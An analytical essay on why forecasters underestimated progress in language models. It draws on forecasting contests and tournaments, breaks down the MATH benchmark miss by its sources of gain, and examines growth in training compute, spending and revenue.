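# Why Forecasters Underestimated Deep-Learning Progress: The Explanations and Their Evidence

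## What was forecast and what happened

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which large networks of simple numerical units learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade use it, including language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Since 2021, researchers have paid people to make numerical forecasts of how fast such systems would improve, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts for language and mathematics were mostly too low, some by a wide margin. People disagree about why, and forecasters need to know which mistake to correct if they are to predict the next few years better.

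Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. A careful forecaster assigns probabilities across the possible scores and describes them with percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The 95th percentile is the score that the forecaster gives the result only a 5% chance of beating. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval, and if the forecaster's probabilities are sound, about nine in ten results should fall inside such intervals. An occasional result outside is therefore expected, but a run of them on the same side suggests that the forecasts were biased.

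The two main kinds of forecaster are superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions such as foreign elections. Domain experts are participants whom the organisers of a forecasting study chose for their knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record.

### The Hypermind contest of 2021

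In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Participants forecast the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates.

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students, and the system must produce its own answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from practice papers and exams in many school, university and professional subjects. According to a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the computer science undergraduates who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%, and expert-level performance on MMLU is about 90%. When the forecasting contest opened, the best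 systems scored about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what is happening in a video clip. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies small pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it, so a high score indicates robustness as well as skill at recognising pictures.

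| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far above the crowd's 90% intervals. The two vision results fell inside theirs, though near the edges. For MATH, the crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the June 2022 score was about what it had forecast for 2025.

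The forecast looked this wrong partly by chance. The paper with the 50.3% score came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Had it appeared a day later, the record would still have been near 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too high. But the crowd would then have underestimated the following year's result instead, for which it had forecast 21%.

Some criticisms of the Hypermind forecasts are fair, but they do not invalidate the result. The participants may have been poor forecasters, or good ones who did not try. There were between 60 and 70 of them, and the money averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 a question. Hypermind's interface also capped the width of the distributions they could enter, so some intervals were narrower than they wanted. However, Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with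 a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score using a tool without such a cap. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, with four years left.

It is not clear that machine-learning researchers would have done better. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 astonished him, and that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. None of them had recorded a numerical forecast, however, so the evidence for what researchers expected in 2021 is limited to Steinhardt's account of his own view and his impression from informal conversations.

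Some forecasts were more accurate a year later. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the forecasts for June 2023, including two he had published in July 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had MATH within their range but missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 went on to score 86.4%. Two questions are a weak basis for ranking forecasters, but they do show that the errors of 2021 could be corrected and that some forecasters corrected them faster than others.

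### The tournament of 2022

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), began while the first Hypermind results were coming in. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 participants from June to October 2022. The tournament focused on the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but it also included many questions whose answers would be known within a few years.

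Superforecasters and domain experts took part in roughly equal numbers. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director described the experts as people who publish on one of the risks or work on it in industry. He said participants first forecast alone, then revised their numbers in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had concluded. They had to write down their reasons at each stage. The aim was to see whether argument would bring the two groups' views closer together. On the existential risks, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

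By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Besides MATH and MMLU, the AI questions covered QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and the year an AI system would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

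| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They are plainly not independent, since one advance in language models can raise several scores at once. If the likelier outcomes always happened whenever the least likely one did, the probability of all four would be each group's lowest figure, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right values lie somewhere between these extremes. Even if the higher values are right, the superforecasters had thought the combined result very improbable,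 though the experts' error could then be bad luck.

The superforecasters' early forecasts were worse than their final ones. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, at about the time the record jumped from 7% to 50%. By June 2023, a year before the period they were forecasting, the record was well above 55%. The experts did not make this mistake, though that may be only because they heard about the jump in time.

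The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but over all the short-range questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between them. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts' greater optimism made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on the climate questions, so their better score on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change, and not only knowledge of the field.

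In the same report, individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two mechanical rules over the 38 questions, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks, but expecting little change worked well for much of the tournament, so it is not surprising that skilled people had acquired the habit.

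### Whether there is a general error

Some of the evidence suggests that forecasters did not generally underestimate progress. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs a project on AI forecasting, asked leading AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay, and received 352 replies. Scott Alexander graded the median answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and judged them "just right" overall. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and six later. Only one miss fell outside their confidence range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. Their median forecast for the history essay was 2023, and Alexander judged that AI could write one that year.

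In 2016 the researchers had no bias about AI as a whole, but they underestimated progress in language. The even split between early and late milestones seems to hide two errors that cancel. Planned Obsolescence points out that progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. Alexander's own table supports this. All six of the early milestones had a median forecast date of 2026 and arrived in 2021 or 2022, and four of the six involve speech, text or code. The late ones include StarCraft, Atari games and laundry.

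The tally also depends on when the forecasts were graded. In 2023, a milestone with a distant median could be counted only if it had already arrived, and it then counted as early. The researchers had put success in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, at 2051, and the proof of theorems fit for the top mathematics journals at 2066. Alexander counted neither milestone. AI systems have since proved theorems of that rank, about forty years ahead of the forecast, so the tally would look less even today.

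Alexander himself then undermines the verdict. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061, but when she asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, it was 2138. People with a worked-out view would not give answers 77 years apart to two questions that mean nearly the same thing. In the summer of 2022, Grace asked a mostly new group of researchers about the milestones again. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median answer, and none came on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that they had placed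 between four and ten years away.

Alexander suggests that many respondents were reporting how hard a task sounded. A medium-hard task sounds five to ten years away no matter when the question is asked. If so, the median predicted dates should move one year later for every year that passes, whereas a stable forecast would not move at all. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. On this reading, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because "five to ten years" happened to be right for several language tasks then but was wrong six years later.

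Another piece of evidence on the sceptical side is an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned in a review published by Open Philanthropy. It found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias, and that bias was towards predicting faster progress than occurred. But the analysis dates from July 2021, before the results on MATH and MMLU and before ChatGPT. Later evidence points towards underestimation. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public still underestimated progress over the eighteen months to October 2026, and that AI experts did so to a lesser extent.

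### What an explanation has to cover

The sceptics are right that "people underestimate AI" is too broad a description. In one contest with one set of rules, forecasters were far too low on mathematics and examination knowledge, nearly right on video recognition, and somewhat too high on adversarial CIFAR-10. General timidity about new technology would not produce that pattern, nor would it lead participants in the XPT to expect too much of hydrogen. Psychology alone does not explain why any bias affected forecasts about language models more than those about robots or robust vision. The technology alone does not explain why superforecasters, experts and the Metaculus crowd missed by different amounts in 2022, since they all faced the same technology. Neither easily explains why some researchers, in the summer of 2022, placed in the future things that machines had already done. The simplest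 explanation is that those researchers had not been following the news outside their own specialities.

There are several possible explanations for the underestimates, and more than one can apply to the same forecast. Forecasters may have neglected the growth of computing power and of spending on it, or assumed linear growth in quantities that were growing exponentially. They may have disbelieved the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and computing power, or believed on theoretical grounds that neural networks could not reason. The benchmarks may have been easier than they looked. Laboratories may have developed new training methods that nobody outside them had reason to expect, and forecasters may have overlooked how much usable data there was and how many tasks a computer can mark automatically. Researchers who remembered earlier disappointments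 may have lowered their forecasts for fear of seeming to hype the field. Finally, forecasters may have made errors common in any field, such as relying on past rates of change, giving ranges that were too narrow, or forecasting a subject they knew only slightly.

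## One miss taken apart: competition mathematics

The MATH forecast is the best of these misses to examine closely because the researchers who broke the record published their system's score at each stage of its construction. The Hypermind crowd expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. The intermediate scores give some idea of which assumptions failed and by how much.

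### Five kinds of error

A forecast of a benchmark score depends on several estimates, even if the forecaster never makes them separately. Developers use inputs *x* (money, computing power and training data) and a method *m* to build a system with ability *a* = *g*<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*). That system then earns a score *s* = *t*(*a*) on the test. The forecaster can be wrong about any of these, and also about how uncertain the forecast is.

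An *input error* is a wrong estimate of *x*. For example, the forecaster expects next year's largest model to use twice as much computing power as this year's, and it uses ten times as much. A *conversion error* is a wrong estimate of *g* for a method already in use. The forecaster predicts the inputs correctly but expects too little ability from them. A *method error* occurs when developers adopt a technique that the forecaster did not allow for, so the same inputs produce more ability than before. A *test error* is a wrong estimate of *t*. The forecaster is right about how able the systems will be but wrong about the score, perhaps because the questions can be answered in an easier way than the forecaster had in mind. A *width error* makes the forecast's spread too narrow, giving extreme results less probability than the evidence available at the time justified.

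A single score cannot distinguish a conversion error from a test error, because in both cases the expected inputs produce an unexpected score. Other tests of the same ability can show which error occurred. If the system does well on those too, the forecaster misjudged the ability, and if it does badly, the forecaster misjudged the test. Similarly, one result outside an interval does not prove a width error. That requires either a run of such misses or evidence of uncertainty that the forecaster ignored.

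### What researchers expected from larger models

The team that created the benchmark, which included Steinhardt, published an explicit conversion from model size to score in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). They measured size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and tested versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, so each tenfold increase in size added about 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or a model of about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

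The line was fairly accurate for general-purpose models. It gives a score of about 10% at 540 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, a model of that size, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, since the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematical exercises and PaLM had no comparable preparation. But a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters passed 40% after Google's researchers trained it on more mathematical text and let it try each problem many times. The extrapolation overestimated the model size needed to reach that score by about 24 orders of magnitude because it held everything except size fixed.

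The same paper gave some evidence that data might matter more. Training on mathematical exercises let the smallest GPT-2 model match a model 130 times larger. Another of its findings turned out to be misleading. Models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering than when they answered immediately. A careful reader in 2021 would have had some reason to expect gains from training on mathematical text, but little reason to expect them from written reasoning.

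### From 6.9% to 50.3%

The record came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on web pages containing mathematics and on research papers. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which is called majority voting.

| Stage | Score on MATH | Gain (points) |
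|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | +1.9 |
| After further training on technical text | 33.6% | +24.8 |
| With majority voting over 64 solutions | 50.3% | +16.7 |

On these figures, the input error about the size of general models explains about 2 of the 43 points, so knowing only PaLM's exact size in advance would barely have improved a forecast.

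The largest gain came from data. The new mathematical collection had 38.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 5% as much text as PaLM's original training data. The pages and papers were public, but earlier tools for collecting web text had often stripped out the formulae, and Google's researchers kept them. Other teams had already used further training on specialised text to improve models at programming. The miss at this stage was therefore mainly an input error about data, combined with a conversion error about how much such data would improve performance.

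Majority voting works because a problem has many possible wrong answers and usually one right one, so correct solutions tend to agree and incorrect ones tend to differ. Researchers published this form of voting in 2022, after the crowd had made its forecast, so it is the clearest method error of the three stages. It was partly foreseeable, though, as researchers were already generating many candidate programs and filtering them by 2021. This stage also involved an input error, since few people would have expected a model to make 64 attempts at every question. Voting explains only part of the miss, because without it the score would still have been 33.6%, about 21 points above the forecast.

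The table does not list written reasoning as a separate method. Google's researchers showed Minerva four worked solutions before each problem, and the model wrote out its working in reply. The published stages include no version of Minerva that answered immediately, so some of the 24.8 points credited to data may come from written reasoning, which had lowered scores in 2021 but helped larger models in 2022.

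The shares also depend on the order in which the steps are counted, because each ingredient increased the effect of the others. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points among the general models, 19.5 among the models further trained on technical text, and 24.9 when those models also used voting. Likewise, the technical text added 12.6 points to the smallest model and 24.8 to the largest. Together, greater size and technical text added 32.1 points to the smallest general model's score, compared with 19.9 for the sum of their separate effects. The estimate that size contributed 2 points therefore holds only if size is counted first.

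Flaws in the benchmark seem to have been a smaller part of the miss. To check whether Minerva had memorised the problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with the most agreement between its attempts. They searched the mathematical web pages for similar text and found none of the problems in the closest matches. When they changed the wording or numbers in 20 others, accuracy did not consistently fall. The benchmark marks only the final answer, so a model can score with faulty reasoning, but this accounted for only about 8% of correct answers in a hand-checked sample, and 30% among the hardest problems. The same model scored 57% on Poland's national school mathematics exam of May 2022, which was written after the researchers had collected their web pages. That matched the previous year's national average. These results are evidence of real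 ability at school mathematics, though Google's researchers were checking their own system and some of the samples were small.

The crowd probably made a width error as well. MATH was five months old in August 2021, and few teams had tried hard to do well on it. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's latest public model in 2022, it scored 19.1%, above the crowd's forecast, though nobody had previously published a result for it. The official record could therefore be far below what existing models could achieve. Large jumps soon after release had also been common on other language benchmarks. Forecasters could have used that history to put more probability on a jump without knowing how it would happen.

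### A forecast with its reasons attached

Two and a half weeks after the Minerva result, Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the numbers and the reasoning behind them. He approached MATH in three ways.

He first listed possible improvements and estimated how much each could add. The largest was a better way to choose among the model's attempts. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version produced a correctly reasoned solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. A perfect selection method could add 25 points, and he could easily imagine a gain of 8. He based some of his other estimates on known gains. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they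 trained them on, and he judged that correcting this would help as much as making PaLM four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points, so he estimated that the correction would add about 4. His median estimate of the total gain was 21 points, assuming that some large company made a serious attempt.

He then looked at the trend in the record, which by his calculation had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate it would reach 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed the record would rise at 60% of that rate, which gave 71%.

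Finally, he estimated the chance of no significant progress. Major language-model papers had appeared at about 1.7 a year, and he guessed 1.1 a year for major papers on mathematics. If such papers arrive at random at a steady rate *λ*, the chance of a year without one is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, which is 18% for language models and 33% for mathematics. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be about 6%. He settled on 12% because gaps in the two kinds of paper are probably correlated and a new language model might not be tested on MATH.

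He combined these, moved slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast, and arrived at a median of 73% for MATH, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th of 90%. His median for MMLU was 82%, mostly because he expected general models to keep improving and someone to combine Chinchilla's strengths with Minerva's in the sciences. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both fell near the middle of his distributions.

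The MATH result came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023). The researchers trained GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They also had it generate solutions to the benchmark's practice problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained it on them so that it would set out its steps in a consistent format. Voting over 1,860 solutions per problem then gave a score of 69.6%. The researchers were mainly interested in better ways to select solutions, and a second model, trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, chose solutions that were right 78.2% of the time. That score did not count for the forecast, because the second model's training data included problems from the test set, though not the 500 used to measure the score.

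In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared his list with his best guess at where the gain came from. He put the total at 18 points, although the difference between the two records is 19.3.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 (points) | Estimated in August 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| Further training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
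| Better written reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. He had also overlooked that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. He had thought of better written reasoning as something to elicit when the model answers, but the gain he identified came from training the model on its own successful solutions.

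Steinhardt judged his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, or perhaps slightly generous. He estimated that the top two improvements on his list would add about 13 points together, but they contributed −1 to the official result. Larger gains elsewhere made up the difference. Selection improved by almost 9 points in OpenAI's experiments, close to the 8 he had imagined, but his rules excluded it. His total was more reliable than its parts because he had listed several routes to progress and did not need all of them to work. Forecasters can handle method errors in the same way, by allowing for general kinds of improvement without knowing which technique will produce them.

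These faults are visible only because Steinhardt published his list before the result. If he had published only a median of 73%, the result would have seemed to confirm whatever he believed about AI progress. Readers can check a list made in advance for errors and omissions, but someone who explains a score afterwards already knows the total and can adjust the parts until they add up to it. This is possible even when every stage has a published score, as with Minerva, where the credit for a larger model varies from about 7 to 25 points depending on the order in which the improvements are counted.

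The test is still weak because the August 2023 estimates in the table are themselves the forecaster's after-the-fact explanation. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so the points for size, balance and data are guesses. The 8 points for written reasoning are based on an analogy with another team's experiment, in which similar training raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 74% to 82%.

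### Why other benchmarks could give a different answer

Even perfect measurements on MATH would explain only the forecasting error on MATH, because the sources of Minerva's gains differed sharply between tests. On MATH, further training on technical text supplied 60% of the gain over PaLM, and voting supplied the rest. On GSM8K, the same training raised the score by 2.3 points, from 56.5% to 58.8%, while voting added 19.7 points. A forecaster who overlooked the effect of training on technical text would therefore have made a much larger error on MATH than on GSM8K.

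In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how many times more computation the original training would have needed to match such gains without the new technique. For Minerva's training on technical text, the estimate was more than 67 times on mathematics tests but about 5 times on science and engineering tests. With voting included, the estimates were more than 2,000 times and more than 6 times. They worked from other teams' published results, many of the figures are only lower bounds, and they had little confidence in any single one. Even so, the gap between the subjects is large enough to rule out a single rate for converting gains from a new technique into general progress.

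The MMLU record rose for different reasons. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, and its Chinchilla reached 67.5% the following March. Both were general language models given only a few example questions before the test, and neither used Minerva's mathematical text or voting. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters because it struck a better balance between model size and training data. A study of MMLU alone would therefore suggest that forecasters underestimated ordinary improvements in general models, and would miss the larger role that specialised data and repeated attempts seem to have played on MATH.

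## Growth in computing power and investment

If general-purpose models improved faster than forecasters expected, the simplest explanation would be that companies put more computing power and money into them than forecasters expected. In its pure form, this explanation depends on two claims. The first is that forecasters underestimated these inputs, and the second is that their benchmark forecasts would have been about right if they had known the true figures. The first claim can be true without the second, and most of the evidence bears only on the first.

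### How fast the inputs grew

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to estimates in *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs are rising more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023 (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1.

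Developers can raise training compute by using more chips, using better chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models lack data on at least one of the three factors. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips accounted for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and better chips for just over a quarter. So a forecaster who predicted improvements in chip speed perfectly, but assumed that companies would keep buying the same number of chips and running them for the same time, would have missed nearly three-quarters of the growth.

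The final training run is only part of what a company spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

### The most expensive training run

The XPT gives the most direct evidence of what forecasters expected. Its participants predicted how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

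Hadshar pointed out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that the superforecasters' figure was too low before the period was half over. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million, the same amount the experts expected for the record at the end of 2024. If costs then rose between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold, the largest run of 2024 cost roughly $140 million to $210 million, which is four to six times the superforecasters' median and about two and a half to three and a half times the experts'. The range is rough because companies rarely publish what a run costs, and estimates vary with how they account for chips that a company owns and will reuse.

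The longer-range forecasts were less accurate. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million to about $300 million by 2050. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, shows that the most expensive training run as of July 2026 had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The forecasters' mistake was to expect growth to slow immediately. A low average rate over 26 years is not absurd in itself, since no company can more than triple its spending every year until 2050.

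In the reasons Hadshar quotes, teams with low forecasts mostly took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another noted that a trend OpenAI published in 2018 implied an experiment costing at least $200 million by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. They were right that the old trend had broken, but they thought growth had stopped when it had only slowed. Later analysis estimated that training compute was doubling about every six months, which is still very fast, rather than every 3.6 months as in the old trend.

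Other arguments were economic. Technology companies were cutting costs in 2022, and some forecasters suspected that researchers had been showing off with their recent spending. Several teams thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would limit spending, but companies used the savings to train larger systems and increased their budgets as well. Some teams also misread the Chinchilla result, which was that models were too large for their training data. One team inferred that models would shrink and use less compute in the near term, but the result was just as much a reason to collect more data and train for longer.

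The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was outside their 90% range for 2024. Some participants used outdated prices and so predicted that the cheapest computing power would cost more in the future than it did at the time. Because the superforecasters underestimated both spending and compute per dollar, and these errors multiply, their implied forecast of training compute was even further too low.

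This is good evidence for the first claim, although the sample was small. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each of the questions on spending, chip prices and efficiency, and only five or six of the experts specialised in AI. At least one forecast, however, now looks too high. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, assumed in her 2020 model of long-range AI progress that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

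The XPT shows only a correlation for the second claim. The superforecasters gave lower spending figures than the experts and also lower odds to the benchmark results. An error about inputs would produce this pattern, but so would general scepticism about AI. Someone who doubts that larger models will be much better has little reason to expect companies to pay for them, so low expectations about ability may have caused the low spending forecasts, rather than the reverse.

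### Revenue in 2025

AI companies can spend more on compute if their revenue grows, and forecasters underestimated that revenue too. In late 2024, AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 (one month's revenue times twelve). The median forecast among the 421 participants was $16 billion, although half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reports that the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

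Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated figure explains about half of the miss and faster growth explains the other half. Epoch AI's own estimate attributes more of the miss to growth. Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have raised $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion.

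Cotra took part and predicted $17 billion. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she thought her forecast had been only somewhat too low if the starting figure was wrong. She had also misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, but decided this made no difference because she had multiplied the figure supplied. Few others seem to have misread it. Of the 33 participants who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue, while the rest were vague.

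Starting from a correct figure did not prevent another underestimate the following year. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first part of 2026. Their figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share.

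Revenue is weaker evidence for an input error than training costs are. It measures what customers pay for the systems, which affects spending on new ones only later, through investment. Money that customers spent in 2025 cannot explain scores from 2022. The survey even counts somewhat against the second claim, because the same participants misjudged revenue by almost half, yet their median forecasts for most benchmarks were close to the results.

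### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The main evidence on the other side comes from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with prize money. Its 111 questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

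Prieto tested for bias by checking where each result fell in the crowd's distribution when the question closed. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, and he found no significant departure from this across all 69 questions. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on hardware and paper counts. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that error.

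If forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress because they expected too little computing power, they should also have underestimated the computing indicators, rather than overestimated them. But those indicators covered such things as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips and the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto notes that most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations and that some of the fastest contain no graphics chips. The indicators did not measure how many chips a company would buy for one training run or how long it would use them, and increases in both supplied most of the growth in training compute. Forecasters could therefore have overestimated chip progress and still greatly underestimated training compute.

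The tournament therefore rules out a general habit of underestimating computing technology, but forecasters may still have underestimated training runs, as the XPT suggests they did. Prieto also cautions that most of the questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards, and that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results. The forecasts were also poor. Only about 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard for such questions. When the crowd was too optimistic, it often missed by a wide margin, with the result more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

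### Whether progress per dollar was slower than expected

Forecasters who underestimated spending could have predicted benchmark scores that were too low without underestimating the technology. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expected a $30 million model to score 50%, and a $200 million model then scored 60%. The forecast was too low, but the forecaster might well have predicted 70% for a model that expensive. In that case, progress was faster per year than the forecaster expected but slower per dollar.

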